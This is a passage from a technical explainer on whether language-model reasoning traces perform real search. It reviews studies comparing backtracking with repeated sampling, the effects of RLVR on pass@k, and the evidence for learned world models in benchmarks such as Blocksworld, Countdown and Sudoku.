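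Chen and colleagues avoided the simplest version of this problem by removing the final decision from every edited trace. But the model could still have copied partial answers from the verdicts at the ends of branches.

### Easy questions and hard ones

How much a trace influences the answer also depends on whether the model needs it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked when the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B became predictable. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's activations, to predict the answer partway through a trace. They also forced the models to answer early, and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the text so far indicated an answer.

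On MMLU-Redux, multiple-choice questions that mostly require recall, the probe could often predict the answer near the start, well before the text indicated it. The models kept writing as though the question was still open. On GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science questions, all three methods began close to chance and improved as the trace went on. Predictions from the probe and the text improved at almost the same rate for R1, but at less similar rates for GPT-OSS. Stopping once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

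Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction changed substantially, which is evidence that they aren't just a borrowed style. But the changes in the text didn't consistently coincide with the changes inside the network.

These results fit those of Puduppully and colleagues, who found that irrelevant traces were enough for short problems but failed on long ones. However, an answer that becomes predictable only gradually shows that the model needs time to compute it, not necessarily that it needs the content of the sentences.

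### Do the maze results apply to large models?

Valmeekam and colleagues trained small maze networks to reproduce traces the researchers had chosen, whereas a large reasoning model trained like R1-Zero learns from traces it generates itself. Such a model would so rarely generate a trace about an entirely different problem that reinforcement learning would have little opportunity to strengthen that behavior.

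The low baseline in the maze experiment is another reason for caution. The small network solved only 10% of Wilson mazes when it trained on solutions alone, while Qwen3-8B solved nearly all of them with a tenth as many examples. The mazes evidently don't require a written search. Qwen's earlier training data may have included similar mazes, as Valmeekam and colleagues acknowledge, but it is also possible that swapped traces fix a problem specific to training a small network from scratch.

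Some evidence from pre-trained models agrees with the maze results. Kambhampati and colleagues report that when they fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models to answer questions, training on incorrect traces with correct answers worked better than training on correct traces. However, fine-tuning can improve answers by bringing out what a model learned in pre-training, which may not depend much on the trace.

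The maze results are therefore weak evidence about whether R1 uses its reasoning, and experiments on the traces of large models are better evidence. The maze results are more relevant to Searchformer, which used the same kind of task and training. Its advantage over networks trained only on solutions could have come from writing more tokens, regardless of their content. This objection applies less to the Stream of Search results, because a Countdown problem counted as solved only if the correct calculation appeared in the trace itself.

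## Does searching within a trace beat sampling more answers?

The test of gain compares a search with many separate attempts that use the same total amount of computation. Separate attempts are a strong baseline because they are simple to run, can run in parallel, and only one of them has to succeed, provided something can recognise the right answer. Whether search does better depends mostly on how well the model can spot its own mistakes.

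### Ten steps and a checker

Suppose a solution takes ten steps, the model gets each step right half the time, and one wrong step ruins the solution. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so independent sampling needs 1,024 full attempts on average, or 10,240 steps.

Now suppose the model checks each step right after drafting it and redrafts it until it passes. With a perfect checker, each step takes two drafts on average, so the whole solution takes about 20.

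A weaker checker might let 10% of wrong steps through. Out of 100 drafts, 50 are right and pass, while 5 are wrong and pass, so about 91% of accepted steps are right. The chance that all ten are right is about 39%. Each run takes about 18 drafts, and if the model can recognise a failed run at the end and start again, it needs about 47 drafts per right answer. If the checker passes a share f of wrong steps, the general formula is:

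drafted steps per right answer = 20 × (1 + f)⁹

| Wrong steps that pass | Runs that end right | Drafted steps per right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 20 |
| 10% | 39% | 47 |
| 20% | 16% | 103 |
| 50% | 1.7% | 769 |
| 100% | 0.1% | 10,240 |

The model is equally good at proposing steps in every row, so the whole difference comes from the checker. Missed mistakes increase the number of drafts needed much more than false alarms do. A checker that catches every wrong step but also rejects half of the right ones only doubles the number of drafts, from 20 to 40.

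The example favours search in several ways. It leaves out the tokens a model uses when it writes out its checks. It also assumes that each new draft is independent of the last, but a real model may well repeat the same mistake. Most importantly, it assumes that a wrong step can be recognised at once, but many bad steps are valid and only later turn out to lead nowhere.

### When a bad step looks fine

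*From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2025) illustrates this with a proof that a² + b² = 6c² has no solution in positive integers that share no factors. A solver might first compare the sizes of the numbers, get stuck, and return to the start. It might then compare the remainders of the two sides after division by 2, but that fails too, because a and b could both be odd. If it goes back one choice and divides by 3 instead, the proof works. A square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1, and a and b can't both be multiples of 3, so the left side leaves 1 or 2 while the right side leaves 0. The solver had to explore the first two ideas to find out that they wouldn't work.

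Their proposed method, the Diligent Learner, trains a model to search depth-first and to decide how far back to go when a line fails. A validator checks the finished solution, which is often easier than finding one. They prove that such a search can be efficient. Let γ be the chance that the next step is right when everything before it is right, let T be a limit on the length of a solution, and let δ be a small tolerance for failure. The model makes at most B attempts to continue from each point:

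B = ln(T/δ) / γ, rounded up

If the model also returns to the right place after its mistakes, it finds a correct solution with probability at least 1 − 4δ and backtracks at most (B − 1)(T − 1) times. For the ten-step example, γ is 0.5. Taking T = 12 and δ = 0.05 gives B = 11, so the model has at least an 80% chance of success with no more than 110 backtracks. This limit on backtracks grows slightly faster than the length of the solution, whereas each extra step doubles the number of answers that independent sampling needs.

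Returning to the right place is the difficult part. In this example, the proof holds only if the model returns to the wrong place no more than about 0.1% of the time. The proof also needs γ to stay high throughout the solution. *Tool Building as a Path to "Superintelligence"* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tested this with logic-circuit puzzles that get harder at each step. In small models, γ fell faster and faster with depth, a decline that frontier models only partly avoided. If γ dropped from 0.5 to 0.05, the limit in the example would rise from 110 backtracks to about 1,200.

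The same argument helps explain why Tree of Thoughts, Yao and colleagues' external search program, suited make-24. A make-24 solution has only three steps, and most of GPT-4's ordinary attempts went wrong at the first, so grading partial solutions early and keeping the best could save a lot of work. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that this breadth-first method can need exponentially many branches when a wrong first step looks fine until much later. Yao and colleagues used a depth-first version for small crosswords, which need about ten steps, but it always backtracked to the previous step, even if the whole approach was wrong.

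*Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) turns the Diligent Learner into a training program. Task-specific checkers label branches as successful or failed, and the model learns from both kinds of branch when to continue, finish or backtrack.

### Should the model remember its failures?

When the Diligent Learner backtracks, the program removes the failed branch from the model's context. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua recommend this because a context full of failures could differ too much from the training examples. Ordinary reasoning models keep failed branches in context, which can help a lot when a model strongly favors the wrong option. Suppose a model picks the wrong one of two options 99% of the time. It needs 100 tries on average to pick the right one if its failures are removed, but at most two if they stay in context and it avoids repeating them.

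Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, analyse this kind of search mathematically. In their idealised procedure:

1. The model writes a complete attempt.
2. If the attempt is wrong, the model reflects on it and marks one step as the mistake.
3. The mark makes that step less likely in future attempts, by subtracting η from the score that the network converts into a probability.
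4. The model starts again, either from the beginning or from an earlier point that it hasn't ruled out.

Each mark divides the odds of the bad step by e^η. The simulations used η = 0.5, so 14 marks would bring a wrong option favoured by 999 to 1 down to roughly even odds. Independent sampling would need about 1,000 tries to pick the right option once.

Their main theorem covers a solution of at most n steps, with at most W options at each point. It assumes that the right option always has a probability of at least γ. It also assumes that once the same mistake has spoiled m attempts, the model identifies it as the first wrong step with a probability of at least p. The model then finds a solution with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of attempts that grows no faster than this, apart from logarithmic factors:

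nWm + (nW / pη) × ln(1/γ) + (1/p²) × ln(1/δ)

This grows in proportion to n, while the number of attempts needed with independent sampling grows exponentially. However, the advantage disappears if the model finds only late mistakes, because rejecting a step rules out only the solutions that are identical up to and including that step. For the last step, that is just one solution. Wolf and colleagues show that if the model marks mistakes only in the second half of the solution until it has ruled out every option there, its chance of getting the first step right may not improve for 2^(n/2) attempts, or about 10¹⁵ for a solution of 100 steps.

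Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar (2026), in *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces*, make a related point using information theory. They study tasks such as planning delivery routes, where a program can score any solution cheaply but the best one is hard to find. If the best solution could be any of N candidates, and the search has gathered an amount of information I about which one it is, then:

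chance of naming the best solution ≤ (I + log 2) / log N

With 1,024 candidates, the success rate is at most (I + 1)/10, where I is the information in bits, so a 90% success rate requires at least 8 bits. Learning that one complete candidate is wrong provides about 0.001 bits. Learning that a first step is wrong provides one bit if half of the candidates begin with it. A search therefore has to get information from each failure that applies to many other candidates.

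The theorem of Wolf and colleagues counts attempts but leaves out the computation each one takes, which grows as the context fills up. W could also be enormous in ordinary language, where there are many ways to write even a single step. And the fourth part of the procedure rules out returning to a line the model has already rejected, although real models often loop back in this way. Wolf and colleagues looked for such loops in failed traces from three models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1, on problems from the 2025 AIME competition.

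| Parameters | Failed traces with loops, random sampling | Failed traces with loops, most likely token only |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 48% | 83% |
| 7 billion | 38% | 52% |
| 14 billion | 28% | 44% |

Larger models looped less, so the assumption may be more realistic for the largest ones. Some evidence also suggests that models can find early mistakes. When Wolf and colleagues planted one error in a chain of arithmetic or algebra, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model could often identify the exact step, though it sometimes chose a later one. But a false calculation is much easier to find than a sensible approach that doesn't work.

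They also cut the traces of the two smaller models at various points and had the model answer 100 times from each point. The chance of a correct answer usually changed little between one self-correction and the next, but it sometimes fell and occasionally rose a lot. A search with unreliable judgments would produce this pattern, although ordinary calculation could also produce sudden jumps.

### Backtracking against repeated attempts

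In the Stream of Search experiments, the network trained only on correct solutions had one try at each Countdown puzzle. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, ran a fairer comparison. They trained small networks from scratch, some on depth-first searches and others on only the correct path from each successful search. At test time, the networks trained on searches wrote one long trace of up to 4,096 tokens, while the others wrote many short answers, and a puzzle counted as solved if any of those answers was right.

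They gave the two methods equal computation instead of equal numbers of tokens, which puts long traces at a disadvantage. A network compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the computation for these comparisons grows with the square of the trace's length. One trace of 4,096 tokens requires about four times as much computation for comparisons as four traces of 1,024 tokens.

Repeated attempts beat backtracking at every budget on Countdown, but backtracking won on difficult Sudoku grids with about 20 of the 81 cells filled in. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the depth of the search. A four-number Countdown puzzle takes three steps and has 1,152 possible lines by their count. A Sudoku grid with 60 empty cells takes dozens of steps, and one wrong digit spoils everything after it, much as in the ten-step example.

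The quality of the training searches mattered too. The depth-first program solved only 57% of the Countdown puzzles but about 98% of the Sudoku grids. The Countdown network copied the program's inefficient order of search and didn't improve with size. The solution-only network did improve with size, and it needed fewer than ten attempts for most of the puzzles it solved. So the Countdown result is partly due to the weakness of one search algorithm. A mixture of 32 search strategies helped, but didn't beat repeated attempts.

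When Qin and colleagues removed one intermediate step from the training searches, so that the network had to work it out internally, backtracking caught up with repeated attempts. The original traces had evidently used many tokens on work the network could do without writing it out.

Reinforcement learning with GRPO improved the backtracking network at every budget. It solved nearly 70% of the Countdown puzzles, compared with 57% for the program it had copied. This roughly matched what the solution-only network had achieved with repeated attempts before reinforcement learning. The solution-only network became much better on its first try, solving a little over 40%, but nearly all of its answers became alike, so further attempts added little. The puzzles it now solved on its first try were ones it could previously solve within 64 attempts.

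These networks had between 3 million and 144 million parameters and played only two games. In both games a program can check an answer instantly, which favours repeated attempts. Without such a check, someone would have to choose among the answers, and the most common one may be wrong.

### Why base models can overtake trained ones

Larger models show the same loss of variety after reinforcement learning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which are rewards a program can check. It measures pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its expected pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

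A made-up test with two problems shows how the ranking can change as k grows:

| Model | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better on a single try. With 256 tries, the base model almost always solves A and usually solves B, which the trained model never solves.

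Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using Qwen, Llama and other models. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. On the 2024 AIME, a base model could solve almost all the problems that its trained version could. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but didn't give them new ways to reason.

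A model that makes 128 tries at a mathematics problem may get the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to 25 hard school problems and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They did the same for hard AIME problems and found one for five of six, leaving out one unclear case. Luck is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a full set of tests.

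They also measured how well the base model could predict the trained model's answers, and found them well within its usual range. This is weaker evidence that training adds no new reasoning, because it covers only two AIME problems and because an answer can be predictable word by word even when its whole sequence of choices is very unlikely. For example, a particular sequence of ten choices, each with even odds, has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring.

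In the same study, a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k. The network's size and design therefore don't explain the limit on what RLVR achieved, since even a small network can learn new solutions when a stronger model provides them.

Pass@k is an awkward measure of whether search helps. It counts answers regardless of length, so equal k doesn't mean equal computation. It also assumes a perfect verifier, but a user without an answer key can't make use of one correct solution among 255 wrong ones. Most importantly, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search. The correct base-model answers that Yue and colleagues present for the hardest AIME problems were often long and reflective, so the base model was sometimes searching as well.

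### Does training also add solutions?

A later study, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), followed individual problems through training. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 tries became solvable, but more stopped being solvable, so the average fell. When the experimenters limited the training updates to a group of problems the model had initially failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

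This undermines the claim that RLVR can't add anything, but 256 failures don't show that a problem is "unsolvable". A model with a 0.1% chance per try would fail all 256 about 77% of the time, so it might solve the problem in the next batch without any training. The higher overall pass@256 is better evidence than changes in which individual problems get solved.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves. If a model has a 1% chance of success and training samples eight answers at a time, about 92% of batches contain no correct answer. Training can then settle on a wrong approach before it has seen the right one. Better methods of exploration might fix this. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) likewise concludes that a crossover reflects how training shifts probability between problems and doesn't establish a limit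 on what the base model can learn. It also cites work arguing that prolonged training on varied domains expands what a model can solve.

The pattern can reverse when models use tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), a trained agent scored 33.5% on one category of tasks with a single try, slightly below its base model's 36.3%. It overtook the base model at around four tries and was 4 percentage points ahead at 64. The gain is small and limited to one category, but it is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues would predict if training only made known solutions more likely. A tool can return information that the model didn't have, which may give training more to learn from.

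### Can search find what sampling would miss?

In principle, searching within a trace can't beat sampling more answers, because a written search is itself one sample from the model. A base model that occasionally checks its work and goes back could produce the same trace by chance, but in practice the probability may be too small to matter. If each step has an even chance of being right, a ten-step problem needs about a thousand attempts, which is feasible. A hundred-step problem would need about 10³⁰, while a model that could reliably catch each mistake and redo only that step would need about 200 single-step drafts.

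In-context search should therefore save the most computation on long problems where mistakes show up soon after they are made. Sudoku fits this description better than Countdown, and Qin and colleagues found that in-context search helped more on Sudoku. On short problems, repeated attempts are hard to beat, especially when a program can check the answers.

For large reasoning models, the evidence is less direct. The pass@k studies compare models before and after training, which changes their policy as well as their search. A better test would take a single trained model, prevent it from returning to earlier steps, and use the tokens saved for extra attempts. If the model then solved fewer problems with the same computation, the difference would be due to search.

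## Is there a learned world model for the reasoning to search in?

Search requires a way to determine where each step would lead. In Xiang and colleagues' decision process, a step only adds a sentence to the text, so the language model itself has to predict what the step would change in the problem. The claim that reasoning is a search over predicted consequences therefore depends on how good those predictions are.

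Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that it has covered learned simulators, video generators and models that predict observations and actions together. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, distinguish representing the current state, such as the position of every block, from predicting how an action would change it. A network may represent the state without being able to make this prediction, which a search needs.

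### Asking a language model to predict the next state

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, made the predictions explicit. In their system, Reasoning via Planning (RAP), one language model uses different prompts to propose actions and to predict the state each action would produce. According to the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), RAP stores an action and a predicted state at each node of its tree, while a method such as ReST-MCTS* stores only the reasoning steps so far.

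An outer program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, as Schultz and colleagues did for board games. At each known state s, it follows the action a with the highest value of:

Q(s, a) + w√(ln N(s) / N(s′))

Q is the estimated future reward, N is the number of visits, s′ is the state that action a leads to, and w is the weight given to rarely tried branches. Where the known branch ends, the model predicts the state after each possible action. The program continues from one of these predicted states until it reaches the goal or a depth limit, then updates Q.

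The main test was Blocksworld, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. In one problem, ordinary chain of thought immediately put the orange block on the red one, as the goal required, but this made another part of the goal impossible to reach from there. RAP began with the same mistake, then tried other branches and found a plan. The table groups the problems by the fewest moves needed to solve them. All rows except GPT-4 use LLaMA-33B, a Meta model from 2023.

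| Method | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| Chain of thought, best of 10 plans | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| RAP, 10 iterations | 100% | 86% | 26% |
| RAP, 20 iterations | 100% | 88% | 42% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 50% | 63% | 40% |

The gain is very large, but not all of it comes from the predictions. An ordinary program listed the legal moves, kept track of the blocks that a move didn't affect, and rewarded states that met more of the goal's conditions. Chain of thought had none of this help and often produced illegal plans.

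RAP also got worse on longer problems. With the stronger Llama-2 70B and example plans of the right length, it solved every two-move problem but only 32% of those that needed twelve moves. Its advantage was small on grade-school mathematics, where it got 48.6% of the problems right with ten iterations, compared with 46.8% for taking the most common of ten ordinary answers. In these problems, an action is a sub-question and the predicted state is its answer, so predicting the next state just means doing the next calculation.

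Hao and colleagues motivate RAP by saying that language models lack an internal world model. RAP got its predictions from an unmodified language model, though, so their results suggest that the model already had useful knowledge of how blocks move but that ordinary chain of thought wasn't making good use of it.

In *Deliberate Reasoning in Language Models as Structure-Aware Planning*, Xiong, Payani and colleagues (2025) tried to make the predictions more accurate. In their system, SWAP, the state is a graph that links each conclusion to the statements it follows from. The model predicts several versions of the next graph, a symbolic check removes the malformed ones, and a second model compares the rest and picks one.

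With Llama 3 8B, SWAP solved 43.2% of the problems in MATH-500. RAP solved 26.2%, slightly fewer than plain chain of thought at 27.8%. When Xiong and colleagues removed the step that compares predicted states, SWAP's score fell to 38.4%, so better predictions did help. Fine-tuning helped more, as SWAP solved only 31.2% without it. That is five points above RAP, which was not fine-tuned either.

### How errors accumulate

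If a model predicts each transition correctly with probability a, and errors are independent, the chance that it simulates n steps without an error is aⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 36% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

A model that is right 98% of the time would do very well on a test of single moves, yet about two thirds of its 50-step simulations would contain a mistake. Xiong and colleagues found a smaller version of this on FOLIO, a set of logic problems. They checked 100 of SWAP's graphs by hand and found that 90% of the nodes were right on average, but only 68% of the graphs were entirely right.

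An error doesn't always make the final answer wrong. SWAP's final answer was right in 81 of those 100 cases, so at least 13 correct answers came with a flawed graph. A model can also notice a mistake and correct it, which the formula leaves out.

Search can make the problem worse, however, because it looks for lines that appear to reach the goal. Suppose one in 100 failing lines contains an error that makes it look successful. A search through 500 failing lines would turn up about five false solutions. Checking finished plans against the real rules would catch them, but it wouldn't recover a good line that the model had rejected because of a wrong prediction.

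### What networks learn about the state

The best-known evidence that sequence models represent states comes from Othello, a board game. In 2022, Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves without giving it the board or the rules. They used a probe to read the state of the board from its activations. When they changed the activations to represent a different board, the network's moves changed to suit that board. This is much stronger evidence than the probe alone because it shows that the network used the representation.

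Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that such representations can be much less coherent than they seem. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions between points in Manhattan, whose street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The networks proposed a legal turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route, and their activations appeared to encode the current location.

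Vafa and colleagues then reconstructed the map that the networks' output implied. It contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. The networks' route planning also broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

Legal moves are a weak test because different states often allow the same ones. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. On a board with 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states, although it knows nothing about the board. They propose two stricter tests:

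- *Compression*: if two sequences lead to the same state, the network should allow the same continuations after both.
- *Distinction*: if two sequences lead to different states, the network should recognise the continuations that are legal after one but not the other.

In these tests, an Othello network trained on synthetic games recovered the true structure of the game, while one trained on championship games did not. This is probably because championship players avoid bad moves, so their games cover only a small part of what is possible. The gap matters for search, which has to predict the consequences of bad moves to reject them.

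In 2025, Vafa and other colleagues reached a similar conclusion in physics. A network trained on planetary orbits predicted them well, but when the researchers adapted it to predict forces, it did not apply Newton's laws. These networks were trained on one narrow kind of data, while a large language model is trained on far more varied text. Still, accurate predictions on familiar sequences are not enough to show that a model could search through unfamiliar ones.

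### Must a capable agent have a world model?

Richens and colleagues prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment, however it was built or trained.

The proof recovers the agent's predictions from its choices. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door, and each push opens it 70% of the time. An experimenter tells the robot that it succeeds if it starts with action A and the door then opens at most k times in 100 pushes, or if it starts with action B and the door then opens more than k times. A capable robot chooses the likelier option, so it starts with B when k is 50, starts with A when k is 90, and switches when k is near 70. The experimenter can infer the 70% from that switching point without looking inside the robot.

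The theorem measures a goal's depth by the number of sub-goals the agent has to achieve in order. Suppose that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, then:

error in the extracted probability ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the door, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.07 of the true value. Better agents and longer goals give a more accurate model. In experiments with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered the transitions with low average error even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

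The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, that the agent can observe everything, and that every state is reachable from every other. It also assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation, whereas language models usually pick tokens at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random, if δ is below one half, and to environments that the agent can only partly observe. It still assumes that every state is reachable from every other.

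That assumption excludes some written reasoning. If the environment is the text, the agent can never return to an earlier state, because the text only gets longer. The rules of Make-24 also prevent the agent from returning, because combining two numbers uses them up.

Blocksworld fits much better, because a player can undo any arrangement. Its moves are also deterministic, so P is always 0 or 1 and the bound on the error is zero. An agent that met the conditions would have to encode the effects of every move exactly. But determinism also makes the conditions very strict. Under the original theorem, a single failure on an achievable goal makes δ equal to 1, and the guarantee disappears. Under Cifuentes's version, the agent must succeed at each achievable goal more than half the time. RAP's 42% success rate on six-move problems is well below that.

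The theorem also does not apply to agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. This is one reason not to infer a world model from good play in four-in-a-row, where deeper lookahead had little effect on the models' moves.

Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that the agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't show that the agent uses a world model to plan. A policy that had learned the right response to every goal would satisfy the theorem's conditions without searching.

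### When the prompt states the rules

A model that can search using stated rules should cope with unfamiliar action names if the prompt explains what each action does. In 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested this by giving the actions in Blocksworld unrelated names such as "attack" and "feast", leaving the underlying problems unchanged. OpenAI's o1-preview solved about 98% of the ordinary problems but only about 53% of the renamed ones.

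The drop shows that the model relied heavily on what it already knew about blocks. But o1-preview still solved 53% of the renamed problems, while earlier language models solved almost none, so it could evidently make some use of rules it had just read. The test isn't entirely neutral, because a word like "attack" has misleading associations.

In June 2025, Apple researchers made a broader argument in *The Illusion of Thinking*, based on tests of reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle. They stated the rules and made the puzzles steadily larger. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size, and near that point the models began to write shorter traces. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs between pegs, giving the models the solution algorithm made little difference.

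Critics objected that some of the tests were impossible to pass. The river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three have no solution, yet the researchers counted the models' answers as failures. Those results should be discarded. Other puzzles needed answers longer than the models' limit of 64,000 tokens. A tower of n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 discs take 32,767 moves, which would need more than 160,000 tokens even at five tokens per move.

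The limit doesn't explain failures on ten discs, which take 1,023 moves, but accumulated errors might. A model needs to get about 99.93% of its moves right to have an even chance of writing that many without a mistake. The Tower of Hanoi is also a poor test of search, because anyone who knows the algorithm never has to consider an alternative. It measures whether a model can keep track of a changing state over a long sequence. The failures are therefore evidence of an unreliable world model, but they don't show that the models can't search.

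Newer models still lose track of states, as they did in some of the Go traces that Bai and colleagues studied. That study didn't measure the accuracy of individual predictions, so it doesn't show how far a current model could simulate before its first error.

### Letting a program supply the consequences

If poor predictions limit a search, replacing them with real results should help. Verbruggen, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-4o in *Execution-Guided Within-Prompt Search for Programming-by-Example*. The model had to write a Python program that fitted given examples of inputs and outputs. In each round it proposed four possible next lines. The system ran them and added them all to one growing prompt, with each result as a comment. The model could build on any earlier line or ignore it.

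One task was to turn "Program-Synthesis" into "PS" and "Large--Language--Model" into "LLM". GPT-4o's first answer split the text at each hyphen and took the first letter of every piece. It didn't account for double hyphens, which leave an empty piece with no first letter. Once the prompt included the actual result of the split, GPT-4o wrote a line of code that skipped empty pieces.

Without the execution results, the search did about as well as ordinary program writing. A single search with those results beat four separate attempts on four of the five benchmarks. The exception was a set of list puzzles whose rules were hard to guess from the examples, so seeing intermediate values helped less.

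Because the model and the search procedure stayed the same, this comparison suggests that GPT-4o could choose among alternatives reasonably well when it knew their consequences, but did not predict those consequences well enough unaided. However, in the version without execution, the model wasn't asked to write down what each line would produce. A reasoning model might do that unprompted and lose less performance without execution. Execution results also help a model that isn't searching, so their benefit isn't limited to choosing between branches.

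Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that transitions become more complex when a model has tools, because the environment then adds its response to the context. An agent that can run code can try a step instead of predicting its effect, so it doesn't need an accurate world model if trying the step takes little time and compute and the agent can undo it. The agent still has to predict the effects of steps it can't undo, such as deleting a database.

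### Searching over states instead of tokens

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that systems should not plan by generating tokens. His 2022 proposal describes an agent with a separate world model that predicts abstract representations of future states. The agent would search for actions whose predicted results score best on its objective function. An abstract state can leave out details that don't affect the plan, whereas a model that predicts text has to generate every word.

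LeCun has also argued that errors in generated text accumulate. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, the chance of staying on course for n tokens is (1 − e)ⁿ. The same calculation applies to simulated transitions, and in both cases it assumes that the model never recovers. Reasoning models sometimes recover, so the argument is weaker against them than against models that write a single direct solution. Predicting abstract states doesn't remove the problem, because those predictions can also drift over many steps.

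*Thoughts-as-Planning* (Liu, Yu and Wu, 2026) uses a latent world model to improve chains of thought. A small network predicts how an edit to the reasoning would change the result, and a planner picks the edits with the best predicted results. This improved accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on grade-school mathematics and by less on most other tasks. But the network models the language model's response to an edit, not the blocks or numbers in the problem, so it is a weak test of LeCun's proposal.

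The main reply to LeCun is that token-generating models have kept improving at tasks that seemed to need a separate world model. In 2023, LLaMA-33B solved none of the six-move Blocksworld problems with ordinary chain of thought, and Hao and colleagues added a tree search to compensate. A year later, o1-preview solved nearly all of the ordinary problems in its test by generating text alone. This is good evidence that generating tokens doesn't rule out planning. It doesn't show that text is the most efficient way to plan, and o1-preview's much lower score on the renamed problems suggests that some of the improvement came from familiarity with problems about blocks.

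## Does the prompt act as the goal of a search?

A world model predicts where each step leads, but a search also needs a goal to compare those predictions with. The strong version of the claim is that the prompt supplies this goal. If so, changing only the stated goal should change which branches the model keeps but not its predictions of where they lead. The rival view is that training has already fixed most of what the model aims for, and the prompt only selects one of many learned habits.

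### From 24 to 36

The make-24 puzzle with 4, 9, 10 and 13 gives a simple test. Changing the target from 24 to 36 makes 4 + 9 a good first step and 10 − 4 a dead end, so a model that searches for the stated goal should now keep the 4 + 9 branch, which it used to reject.

A value estimate can make this switch without any new training, as long as it refers to the target. The sum heuristic that Gandhi and colleagues used in Countdown is an example:

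| Opening | Numbers left | Sum | Distance from 24 | Distance from 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | 36 | 12 | 0 |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | 28 | 4 | 8 |

This heuristic ranks 10 − 4 above 4 + 9 when the target is 24, and the reverse when the target is 36. A rule of thumb such as "avoid being left with two 13s" would lead to the right choice for 24 and the wrong one for 36.

One puzzle isn't enough, because the four starting numbers add up to 36 and a model that always tries adding everything first would pass without considering alternatives. A fair test needs many targets, including some that require first moves the model usually avoids. It also needs prompts that change the wording but not the goal, such as "make two dozen", since these shouldn't affect a search. A harder test would change the target mid-trace, just after the model has rejected 4 + 9. A model that is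 searching could return directly to that branch, because it has already worked out which numbers are left.

The Stream of Search network comes close to passing the basic test. It did almost as well with new targets as with familiar ones, so it had evidently learned to use the target as an input. But its traces repeated the target in every state, and all its training puzzles had the same kind of goal. Changing "reach 24" to "reach 36" is a much smaller change than replacing it with "get as close to 36 as you can without reaching it".

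### A search that accepts any goal

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, includes this flexibility in his definition of search. *What's General-Purpose Search* describes a process that takes any goal from a fairly wide range and returns a plan that achieves it. This is search in the broad sense, so the definition doesn't specify how the process finds the plan. Wentworth thinks generating whole plans and discarding the bad ones is usually a poor method. Someone planning a trip to the shops is more likely to start with the tightest constraint, such as a free hour in the calendar, and decide later which shop to visit.

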